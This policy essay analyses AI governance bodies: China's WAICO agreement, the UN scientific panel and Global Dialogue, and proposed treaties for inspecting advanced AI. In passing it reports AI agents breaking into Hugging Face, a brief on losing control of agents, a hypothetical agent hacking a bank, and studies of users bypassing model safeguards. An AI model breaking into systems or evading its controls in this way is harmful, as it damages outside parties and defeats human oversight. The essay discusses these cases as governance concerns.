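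Magliveras thinks WAICO might nevertheless produce hard law, perhaps as binding principles and guidelines that would not need a new treaty. The functions he describes give little basis for this. "Align" and "coordinate" describe voluntary work, and members would expect the founding text to state any power to bind them, as Articles 21 and 22 of the WHO Constitution do. WAICO's guidelines may still matter if members copy them into national law or public procurement contracts.

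Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI, but Magliveras notes that Article 2, on purposes, contains no such limit. Where the limit appears matters less than how hard it is to apply, since the same model can translate both hospital records and intercepted messages. WAICO's support for open-source AI may keep secret military work out of joint projects, much as CERN's duty to publish keeps such work out of its laboratory, but armies could still download what those projects release.

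### Legal status

Magliveras mentions no clause on WAICO's legal personality, but he does not discuss every article, so the agreement may still contain one. The closest known wording comes from the Chinese ministry, which says the agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization".

Those words would probably be enough to give WAICO personality in international law. They suggest that the founders wanted a separate body, which satisfies the will theory. WAICO will also have its own organs and can decide against the wishes of some members, which satisfies the objective theory. It is less certain that states outside WAICO would have to recognise its personality, because the International Court of Justice based the UN's "objective" personality on the support of fifty states, and WAICO could begin with three.

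National law is the more practical difficulty. If WAICO wants to rent computing power in Nairobi or sue a supplier in Jakarta, a local court has to recognise it as a legal person. Without a clause on this, recognition depends on each member's own law. China will presumably give WAICO legal capacity in Shanghai through a headquarters agreement or a statute. Courts elsewhere might then recognise it on the basis of that one member's law, as the House of Lords did with the Arab Monetary Fund. In that case, WAICO's standing abroad would rest on Chinese law, an awkward position for a body that describes itself as independent.

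### Two organs and an undefined chair

Article 5 creates only a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions and is evidently a plenary body, since its quorum is two thirds of all member states. WAICO has no smaller organ to act between the Council's annual sessions, though the Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

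The Council elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, according to Magliveras, who expects the rules of procedure to do so. Whoever drafts those rules will have unusual influence, because they could make the chairperson a neutral figure who runs the annual meeting or someone who directs the Secretariat between meetings. SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing.

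The Council may also admit observers, which SESEC describes as non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. That description leaves out companies, universities and civil society groups. Unlike the ITU, WAICO apparently gives companies no defined status. Since private companies build most advanced AI, WAICO would need another way to involve them, most likely through working groups or joint projects.

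### How many votes a decision needs

Article 7 sets the quorum at two thirds of all members. The Council must seek consensus, but if it exhausts "every effort" without reaching it, a draft decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting. Fractions round up, so two thirds of 29 members means 20, since 19 is slightly too few.

| Members of WAICO | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Yes votes needed if every member attends and votes |
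|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures. He calculates that 13 votes would carry a decision with 29 members, and that one would be enough with three. Both figures fall short of two-thirds of the members present, since 13 of 20 is 65 per cent and one of two is half. They would be correct if one member present abstained, assuming that WAICO follows the General Assembly in treating an abstaining member as not voting. Thirteen would then be a two-thirds majority of the 19 votes cast, and in the three-member case the single vote in favour would be unanimous.

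For a meeting with Q members present, of whom A abstain, the rule is:

yes votes needed = ⅔ × (Q − A), rounded up

If only 26 of the 38 members attend, the minimum for a quorum, a proposal needs 18 votes to pass when nobody abstains. It needs 16 votes if two members abstain, 12 if eight abstain, and 8 if 14 abstain, which is about a fifth of the membership. A majority this small is unlikely on anything important, since opponents would attend and vote no, but it is plausible on routine matters, because many signatories will send a junior diplomat without instructions or send nobody.

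A minority can also stop a decision. If all 38 members attend and vote, 13 votes against a proposal will defeat it. The same 13 members could instead stay away, which would leave the meeting one short of its quorum and block every item on the agenda, including unopposed ones.

As far as Magliveras's account shows, China has one vote, like every other member, and cannot block a vote alone once the Council gives up on consensus. It may have more control over when that happens. Magliveras describes no time limit for talks and no rule on who decides that members have exhausted their efforts to agree. If the chairperson decides, they could keep an unwelcome proposal in consultations for years or call a vote after a few hours.

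### Starting with three members

Magliveras's main concern is the entry-into-force clause, which would let WAICO start with three members. Two of them could then meet and make decisions. He thinks this would make WAICO a bilateral arrangement and defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

The Council must adopt financial regulations, fix dues, elect a chairperson and approve applications to join, and it presumably adopts the rules of procedure too. Two governments could make all these important early decisions in a week. Once membership reached 38, changing them would require two-thirds of those voting, which means 18 votes at a bare quorum with no abstentions. States that ratified late because their parliaments took longer would then have to win over many others to undo rules they never discussed.

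The low threshold can reasonably be defended because it lets three willing governments bring WAICO into force while interest is still high, whereas the test ban treaty has waited thirty years for particular states to ratify. China also has good reasons not to exploit the early period, since it wants WAICO to look like a global body and 37 other states have signed. The founders could have kept the fast start and limited the damage by making all decisions in the first two years provisional, or by requiring 15 members before the Council could adopt permanent rules.

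Article 10 lets any state apply to join later and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve the application. Article 7 appears to cover these decisions too, so no single member would have a veto. A member that wants to leave must give at least one year's written notice under Article 17 and still owes its unpaid dues. This is an ordinary withdrawal clause, and it is better than having none, as in the WHO's constitution.

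### Dues, gifts and fees

Article 9 lets WAICO draw on annual dues, outside contributions and revenue from its cooperative projects. The Council sets each member's dues based on its contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail. It can also consider the member's level of development and capacity to pay.

Magliveras finds the choice of the UPU puzzling. Convenience may explain it, because nearly every state belongs to the UPU and so already has a class. The UPU has ten ordinary classes and one more for the least developed countries. Its highest ordinary class pays 50 units and its lowest class pays half a unit, so the largest payers owe 100 times as much as the smallest. The ratio on the UN's regular scale is 22,000 to one. If WAICO copies the UPU's ratios, small members will pay a larger share of its budget than they do at the United Nations,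 and China will pay a smaller share than its economy would suggest. This would reduce WAICO's dependence on its host country, but it could be expensive for Lesotho or Dominica unless the total budget stays small.

Outside money may matter more. WAICO can accept contributions from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities if the Council approves and the gift does not restrict or distort WAICO's purposes. Magliveras reports no cap on the size of a gift. An AI company could pay for a programme that trains civil servants to use its model, and the Council would have to decide whether that distorts WAICO's purposes. Projects that earn revenue raise a similar problem, because an organisation that charges a fee to match buyers with sellers has an interest in the sale. WAICO's founders could easily have copied the limits on private money in the charter of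 the Organisation of Southern Cooperation.

### The UN panel

The General Assembly took a different approach, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. Both deal only with non-military AI. UN members had promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, whose AI commitments appear in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*.

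The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. It must publish one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, based on existing research. The report should be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. For example, the panel can write that a safeguard often fails, but not that governments should ban the product. It can also publish briefings on particular topics, set up working groups and consult outside experts. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, answer questions in the General Assembly once or twice a year.

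Resolution 79/325 lays down how the panel's members get their seats:

1. The UN Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates with published criteria.
2. Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and those appointed keep the disclosure up to date.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, balancing disciplines, regions and sexes and taking account of candidates whom governments put forward.
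4. The General Assembly appoints them.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the panel must include at least 20 nationalities. No member may work for the UN system. The limits on nationality and affiliation make it hard for one country or company to dominate, but people at a few American and Chinese companies hold much of the knowledge about the most advanced models. The panel can invite them to informal consultations, though the resolution does not oblige companies to answer its questions or show it unreleased models.

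The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Its objection had no legal effect, and American experts can serve on the panel regardless of their government's position.

The panel is better protected from governments than the IPCC in one respect, because the resolution does not require them to approve its report line by line. But governments may find it easier to ignore a text they never approved. The panel's timetable is tight. The resolution requires it to present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. The IPCC took about two years to produce its first assessment.

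The resolution does not stagger the panel's 40 three-year terms, so the Assembly could replace every member at once in early 2029. Replacing a third of the members each year would have kept some experienced members on the panel.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups for one or two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It has no members and takes no votes. Its subjects include safe AI systems, help for developing countries, human rights, human oversight and open-source software. To save money, the Assembly decided that it would be held alongside existing meetings, with an ITU conference in Geneva in 2026 and a UN forum on science and technology in New York in 2027.

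Even if speeches took up all of two six-hour days, each of the 193 UN members would have less than four minutes. The two co-chairs of each session write a summary in their own name, so governments do not have to negotiate a text. The 2027 session could have more lasting results, because its co-chairs must also consult governments on which AI issues need international attention. Their findings go into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide to widen both mandates.

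Neither body has its own budget. The Secretary-General has to find staff "within existing resources", which is difficult while the United Nations is short of cash. The Assembly encourages governments, companies and foundations to help. Voluntary contributions can pay for people from developing countries to attend, and the UN must publish who gave the money.

| | WAICO | UN scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
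|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty, which needs three ratifications | General Assembly resolution | The same resolution |
| Purpose | Cooperation, access to AI and common rules, for civilian AI | Yearly assessment of research on non-military AI | Discussion of how to govern non-military AI |
| Who takes part | States that ratify or accede; 38 had signed by November 2026 | 40 experts, at most two of one nationality | Governments, companies, researchers and other groups |
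| How it decides | Consensus, then two thirds of the votes cast | It organises its own work; the Assembly appoints its members | It does not decide; the co-chairs write a summary |
| Power over states | No clear power to bind or inspect | None | None |
| Money | Dues, outside contributions and project revenue | Existing UN resources and voluntary help | Existing UN resources and voluntary help |
| Work by late 2026 | Signatures and one known ratification | Members appointed | One session |

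If WAICO gets the ratifications it needs, it will have its own income, staff and agenda, unlike the UN scientific panel.

### What supporters expect of WAICO

Supporters' first argument for WAICO is about representation. *Economic Daily* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, argues that the rules for AI lag behind the technology, that existing efforts are fragmented, and that developing countries have far too little say in them. President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, in a speech quoted in Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The RCC, a regional communications body for post-Soviet countries, welcomed rules that would take account of countries still building their digital capacity in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

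The complaint about representation is fair. The OECD wrote its AI principles for a membership of mostly rich countries, and the Council of Europe drafted its convention with a small group of non-members. Zambia could join WAICO from the start and have the same vote as China. It could also hope for practical benefits, since Serbia's government gave joint research and shared experience as its reasons for taking part and did not mention global rules.

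Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, thinks these practical benefits are the main attraction. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she writes that observers may be wrong to treat WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms. Xi promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. She suspects WAICO will mostly house work that China already does with individual countries.

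### What critics fear

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, is more critical of WAICO in the same CEIAS collection. He sees it as one of several parallel institutions through which China promotes state control of information as a legitimate alternative to human rights standards. WAICO could do this without replacing the existing forums, by training officials and coordinating standards until Chinese practice looked normal. Its members could then argue for that practice at the United Nations. Caster is particularly troubled that Serbia signed, because its signature gives the project some European legitimacy.

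Blablová describes how Chinese norms may also spread less deliberately, through software instead of documents. Many countries already use Chinese open models because they are cheap and permissively licensed. She also cites studies in which users could get around the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones. If WAICO pushed its members towards stricter testing, it could make these models safer. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, doubts that China's companies can keep financing the strategy, because they earn very little from models that anyone can download.

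The agreement gives some support to both camps. It has no Chinese veto or permanent Chinese seat, at least in the articles that Magliveras describes, which separates it sharply from the Board of Peace. But China proposed WAICO, hosts it, ratified first and has far more AI to offer than most other signatories. A government that hopes for cheap models and free training has little reason to vote against the country that supplies them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Early evidence will come from who heads the Secretariat, how much of the budget China pays beyond its dues, and whose drafts the working groups use.

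### The absence of the United States and the EU

Magliveras expects that the European Union will never be interested in joining WAICO, because it already has binding rules in its AI Act of 2024. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the Union also ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2026. Article 10 is a further obstacle because it allows only states to be members, so the Union could only be an observer. Its 27 member states could apply individually, but they have handed much of their power over AI rules to the Union and would find it hard to negotiate on standards without it. The FAO changed its constitution to solve this problem, and WAICO's founders could have included a similar clause if they had wanted the Union as a member.

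The United States is unlikely to join WAICO for political reasons. It began leaving dozens of international bodies in January 2026, and a month later it opposed even a panel that only summarises research. Without the United States, WAICO has no member government with authority over the American companies that build many of the most advanced models. This matters little for training officials or sharing weather forecasts, but much more for addressing AI's risks together, because WAICO's members could agree on a safety standard that those companies had no duty to follow.

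## Drafting a statute for a body that oversees advanced AI

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also extend to the companies that build AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

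Guterres asked for a framework and "independent oversight", but not for a new organisation. The framework could be a treaty, a General Assembly resolution or a set of voluntary standards, and the oversight could range from a panel of experts to inspectors with a right of entry. He leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to choose among these options.

Governments disagree about whether to create such a body. In September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. The same month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for safeguards, and Britain promised to seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. But *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security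 Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) also quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who opposed any "new global governance structure". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He preferred an agreement with company executives that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

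A treaty that needs American ratification therefore has little chance at present. Some lawyers think the American position misjudges the country's own interests. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If either government comes to agree, negotiators will need a text quickly, and several people have already written parts of one. Their proposals give an AI body one of three jobs: assessing risks, setting and checking rules, or building AI jointly.

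### Assessing risks

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman (a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (the president of the Carnegie Endowment) and several colleagues proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Experts would regularly evaluate what AI can do and what could go wrong. The proposal deliberately left the response, including regulation, to governments, which made it easier for rival states to accept.

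The UN's scientific panel on AI now does much of this work, and it publishes more than an annual report. In September 2026 it published a brief on the risk of losing control of AI agents. The brief used evidence from an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shows that a body of this kind can respond to events within months.

The expert body still depends on what companies choose to tell it. A stronger founding text would let the experts put written questions to developers through their home governments, set a deadline for answers and publish any refusal, although only a treaty could make answers compulsory. The text should also give states no vote on the findings, and it would need a confidentiality rule because the most useful evidence concerns models that nobody outside the company has seen.

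### Setting and checking rules

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators enforced them. Certified countries would refuse imports made using AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. ICAO similarly audits national aviation authorities, and other countries can turn away aircraft from a state that fails to supervise its airlines.

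Certification spares the organisation from sending foreign inspectors into private companies, and it gives countries a commercial reason to join. French President Emmanuel Macron similarly argued at the Barbados summit that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the declaration. However, a customs officer can check whether an aircraft has a certificate but can't see which AI model helped to design a pump. Certification also works only if importing countries are willing to refuse goods from a large trading partner.

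*Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) sets out the law researcher Jianyun Huang's design for a treaty body that could bind its members directly. The design uses the name WAICO but gives the body much stronger powers than the real organisation of that name, whose founding agreement was signed by states in the month of publication. States would first conclude a general convention and then add protocols as agreement grew. The body would set binding standards for high-risk civilian uses of AI, monitor compliance and run a fund to transfer technology to poorer countries. Separate units for sharing computing power and for evaluating advanced models would each have their own protocol and voting rules.

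Huang deliberately leaves military AI to other treaties, which makes the convention easier to sign but lets a government exempt a model by giving it to the army. The plan provides for equality among states in the plenary but leaves the voting majorities to the protocols. This postpones the most difficult negotiation, because a country with leading AI companies will want to know before ratifying the convention who can outvote it.

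The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superhuman AI could kill everyone. This draft treaty would stop the development of such systems, possibly for decades. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already combined a moratorium with ideas from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 2025 text adds thresholds, deadlines and a full set of powers.

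The proposed coalition has only two organs, an Executive Council and a Technical Body. The United States and China are the Council's only initial members. They must agree on every new policy, and either can veto any decision of the Technical Body. They also appoint the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall that person at any time. Other member countries have no vote, although the Council may invite some of them to its discussions. Only Council members pay assessed dues.

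Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as a way to change the rules quickly, and they leave later membership open because they expect governments to bargain over it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not join as a state without Chinese consent. They suggest that it could accept chip inspections much as it already accepts nuclear inspections, under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. The article on organs does not cover legal personality, which a body that hires inspectors and holds companies' secrets would need.

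The draft's greatest weakness is its treatment of countries other than the United States and China. A hospital group in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the Technical Body had granted an exemption, and Brazil would have no vote on the rule. The draft assumes countries will accept this because they will fear superintelligence, want access to chips or face sanctions. Governments might sign for those reasons, but a government that joined under pressure would have little reason to report violations by its own companies.

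### Building AI together

Other proposals would have countries develop AI in a shared laboratory. Many of these proposals invoke CERN, but they differ on the laboratory's purpose. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues described a project that would pool computing power and researchers to make AI safer. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further that year and proposed that only a single multinational project could build the most advanced AI, while everyone else observed a moratorium.

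CERN is a good precedent for pooling money and equipment, but a poor one for handling the results. It publishes its findings because they give no country a military advantage. A joint AI laboratory that published a powerful model would make it available to criminals and armies everywhere. If it kept the model secret, it would lose the openness that makes CERN easy to trust. The host country would also have physical control of the computers, and the laboratory would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

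Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, have suggested Intelsat as a better model. The United States and other mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite system. Votes depended on investment. Comsat, the American company in the scheme, began with 61 per cent of the votes, and the founders agreed that new members could not reduce its share below 50.6 per cent. Important decisions needed a share of the votes at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest investor's, which meant 73.5 per cent at the start. Comsat could therefore block any important decision but needed partners to pass one.

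Intelsat's members wanted to share control of a technology in which the United States had a long lead, much as its allies might want to share control of AI today. The United States accepted less control over time, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes. But the Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik did Intelsat no great harm, but a second project to build the most powerful AI could restart the race that the joint project was supposed to end.

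The statute of any joint project must therefore specify whether members may continue rival projects, who may use the finished models, and what happens to a departing member's copies. Neither CERN nor Intelsat had to emphasise such clauses.

| Clause | Assessing risks | Setting and checking rules | Building AI jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Report on the evidence, with no power to regulate | Set minimum rules for advanced AI and check that members apply them | Carry out named kinds of research or build shared models |
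| Members | Experts who serve as individuals | States, including most of those with leading developers | States that pay, with a charge for late entry |
| Votes | Governments do not vote on findings | A majority of all members and of the states with leading developers | By contribution, with a ceiling for each member |
| Legal status | The UN's own personality is enough | Separate personality, and immunity tied to a claims procedure | Separate personality, with clear title to chips and models |
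| Companies | Answer questions | Open their sites and records under national law | Supply equipment or invest, under contract |
| Route | General Assembly resolution | Treaty | Treaty among the partners |

### A definition that survives new technology

A body that regulates "advanced AI" needs a test that an inspector can apply. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can measure that ability before training a model, so their draft sets limits based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP). It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Existing models may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

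To support these limits, the draft requires anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. An undeclared cluster of this size running at full speed would take roughly a week to reach the monitored threshold and two years to reach the banned one.

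Any fixed number goes out of date. According to an estimate that the draft cites, better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year:

equivalent size of a permitted run after *t* years = 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

After four years, a developer at the legal limit could build a model that would have needed 81 times as many operations at the start. Scher and colleagues respond by letting the Technical Body propose new thresholds and by banning research into better training methods. Scientists would probably resist the research ban most, and compliance with it is harder to check than the number of chips.

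A statute could instead describe the danger in general terms and put the numerical limits in an annex, where they would fall by two thirds every year unless the council voted otherwise. A deadlocked council would then not leave an obsolete one in force. This would work only for a while, because the ban would start at about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years and would eventually cover ordinary computers. The annex should therefore also use tests of what finished models can do.

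The same draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. This rule of evidence is useful because inspectors have to prove what happened in the data centre, but not what its owner intended.

### Access, custody and leaks

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to check compliance and gives an example of how a country might evade each. An access clause should therefore allow several methods, such as site visits, chip records, staff interviews and protected reports from whistleblowers.

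Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, members would have 120 days to gather and register their large chip clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and announce chip transfers 14 days ahead. Before a monitored training run, the developer would show inspectors all its code and data. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, and a log would record what they looked at.

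The Chemical Weapons Convention is a helpful precedent for inspecting private companies, because its inspectors routinely visit commercial chemical plants. But its access rules would need changes for AI. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off computer systems to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors examining AI systems would learn very little without access to the computers.

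Custody clauses also have to treat chips and models differently. Inspectors can count chips, seal them and monitor the exits of the buildings that hold them. American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile factories in the 1980s and 1990s by checking the trucks that left, as AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, recounts. A trained model is a file that someone can copy while leaving the original in place, so finding the original does not show that no one has copied it. A joint laboratory could encrypt its models and divide the keys among several members, which would at least prevent the host country from running them alone.

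Companies will ask who pays if an inspector leaks a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the organisation it established is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. Huang points to the International Space Station, whose partners agreed not to bring claims against each other. Either rule would keep an AI oversight body solvent, but would also give companies a strong reason to obstruct inspections. A fairer clause would create an insured fund with a ceiling on each claim, lift the immunity of the person responsible and require members to make such leaks a crime.

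### What companies may do and must do

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) observes that the decisions of leading AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Treaty inspectors answer to governments, but *The world has arms control regimes* (Tech Policy Press) points out that AI companies' own safety experts answer to a chief executive and a board in a competitive market.

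Huang proposes an advisory council in which developers, governments and affected communities have an equal voice, which borrows from the ILO's system of government, employer and worker delegates. Developers can give valuable advice about testing, but their votes on how strictly to test their own products would be much less useful. The council should therefore remain advisory, and its members should declare their financial interests.

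Intelsat shows how companies can have duties without becoming members. Governments signed one agreement, and the telecommunications operators they chose, some of them private, signed another about money and operations. An AI treaty could likewise oblige each government to make its leading developers sign an operating agreement with the organisation. This agreement would cover inspections, reports of serious incidents and protection of secrets. If a company broke it, the home government would have to impose penalties under national law.

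Countries that buy AI but don't develop it need protection too. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted the power to cut off a model in an emergency and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". Drafters could turn both demands into standard terms for anyone who sells advanced AI in a member state. These terms would give small countries some protection that did not depend on winning votes.

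### Decisions that cannot wait

A council that meets three times a year is too slow to respond to an AI agent that is breaking into computers. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the size of permitted chip clusters and the boundaries of banned research if delay would be dangerous. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Technical Body can also pause a monitored training run if the model shows worrying abilities.

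These powers are broad for one official to hold, so a statute should tie them to events that outsiders can check, such as the theft of a model, an attack by an AI agent on an outside system or the discovery of an undeclared cluster. The procedure could be:

1. The company reports the event to its government and the organisation within 24 hours.
2. The Director-General may order a pause of up to 30 days that covers only the systems involved, and must give reasons.
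3. The council meets within 72 hours and can lift the order by a simple majority.
4. The order ends after 30 days unless the council extends it under its normal voting rule.
5. An independent panel reviews the case afterwards and can award compensation if the order had no reasonable basis.

Every member would also need a national law that makes such an order effective immediately. Otherwise the company could carry on while it challenged the order in court.

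### Sixty members, four of them with leading developers

Suppose a treaty body has 60 members, all of which vote, and four are home to the leading AI developers. Under a two-thirds rule, 40 votes pass a proposal, so 40 of the other 56 members could bind all four developer states without their support. The founders could also require three of those four states to agree. Any two of them could then block a proposal, even if the other 58 members supported it.

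To compare the rules, assume that each developer state independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting any given proposal, and that at least 40 of the 56 other members always support it.

| Rule | Developer states that can block together | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance that a given developer state is bound against its will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all members | None | 100% | 20% |
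| Two thirds, including two of the four | Any three | 97% | 18% |
| Two thirds, including three of the four | Any two | 82% | 10% |
| Two thirds, including all four | Any one | 41% | 0% |

Under the three-of-four rule, for example, a developer state loses a vote only if it objects (20 per cent) and the other three all agree (0.8³, or about 51 per cent). Multiplying these probabilities gives it about a 10 per cent chance of losing.

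A government will join if it expects to gain more than it risks:

benefit of membership > chance of being bound unwillingly × cost when that happens

Suppose the benefit is worth 1 unit per decision and being bound unwillingly does 8 units of harm. Under the plain rule the expected harm is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 units, so the developer state stays out. Under the three-of-four rule it is about 0.8 units, so the state joins. The plain rule lets the 56 other states pass every proposal, but if the four developer states stay out, the resulting rules bind none of the leading developers. The 56 would do better to lose 18 per cent of their proposals and have the remaining 82 per cent apply to those companies.

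Governments do not vote independently, however. If the four were the United States, two of its close allies and China, the three allies could bind China, but China alone could never block them. China would probably refuse to join on those terms. The founders would then have to give a veto to all four, or at least to both the United States and China, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. A veto makes the most sense for permanent limits on AI development. It makes much less sense for inspections, because a suspected country could block an inspection of itself.

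The statute also has to identify the four countries without naming them permanently. It could use a published measure, such as the computing power used in the largest training runs by companies based in each country, and have the secretariat update the list every two years. This would avoid the argument over which countries are "most advanced" that has troubled the IAEA's Board.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

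Politicians often compare AI with nuclear technology. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports an example from the contest to succeed Guterres. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread was hard to control.

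He is right about finished models, which people can copy in minutes and run on far fewer chips than it took to train them, but less so about training the largest models. According to an article in War on the Rocks that uses research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, a technology is easier to inspect if its dangerous uses look different from its harmless ones and if it is not deeply embedded in ordinary industry. Biotechnology fails both tests, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips falls in between, because inspectors can find the building but must look at the computers' work to know what the chips are doing.

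International inspection is possible on a large scale. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to AMC Insights. Inspecting quickly enough is harder. Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around the weeks or months it takes to turn material into a weapon, but a stolen model is usable as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it. An AI body therefore needs to monitor the largest sites continuously and visit them occasionally to check that the monitoring works.

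The incentives for restraining AI and nuclear technology also differ. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a supporter of the draft treaty estimates that the AI industry is very roughly 30 times larger than the nuclear one, so governments would give up much more by restraining it. The speaker adds that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over an enemy, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would also kill its owner. This gives leaders a strong reason for restraint if they believe it, but a leader who expects to control the system will try to build it first.

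The history of arms control also suggests that timing matters. Governments concluded 17 arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, according to AMC Insights (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It relied on a commission in which the two countries decided by consensus, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023. An AI treaty that left all verification to the United States and China could fail in the same way. An international staff of inspectors could at least keep working in the other member states.

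### One organisation or several

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, of the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2024 that the world will not get a single AI organisation and should not wait for one. They expected a "regime complex", a group of overlapping institutions with no central authority. AI affects medicine, trade, policing and war, and governments want different things in each. A single body would have to settle all these disagreements in one negotiation, while several smaller ones can move at their own pace and draw on existing expertise. The OPCW, for example, published a report on AI and chemical weapons in March 2026, and it knows far more about the subject than a new organisation would.

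*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) distinguishes clubs of like-minded countries, which accept a small membership in return for shared values, from WAICO, whose only requirement is that members be sovereign states. These two approaches to membership would be hard to combine.

But a regime complex can have many institutions and still leave the main task undone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the Council of Europe's convention is the only binding agreement among the main international AI instruments, and it does not provide for inspectors. Huang adds that fragmented rules let developers move to the weakest jurisdiction. Overlapping bodies also favour governments that can afford to send experts to all of them. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 had never taken part in a discussion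 on AI. These countries are unlikely to have staff to spare for many more forums.

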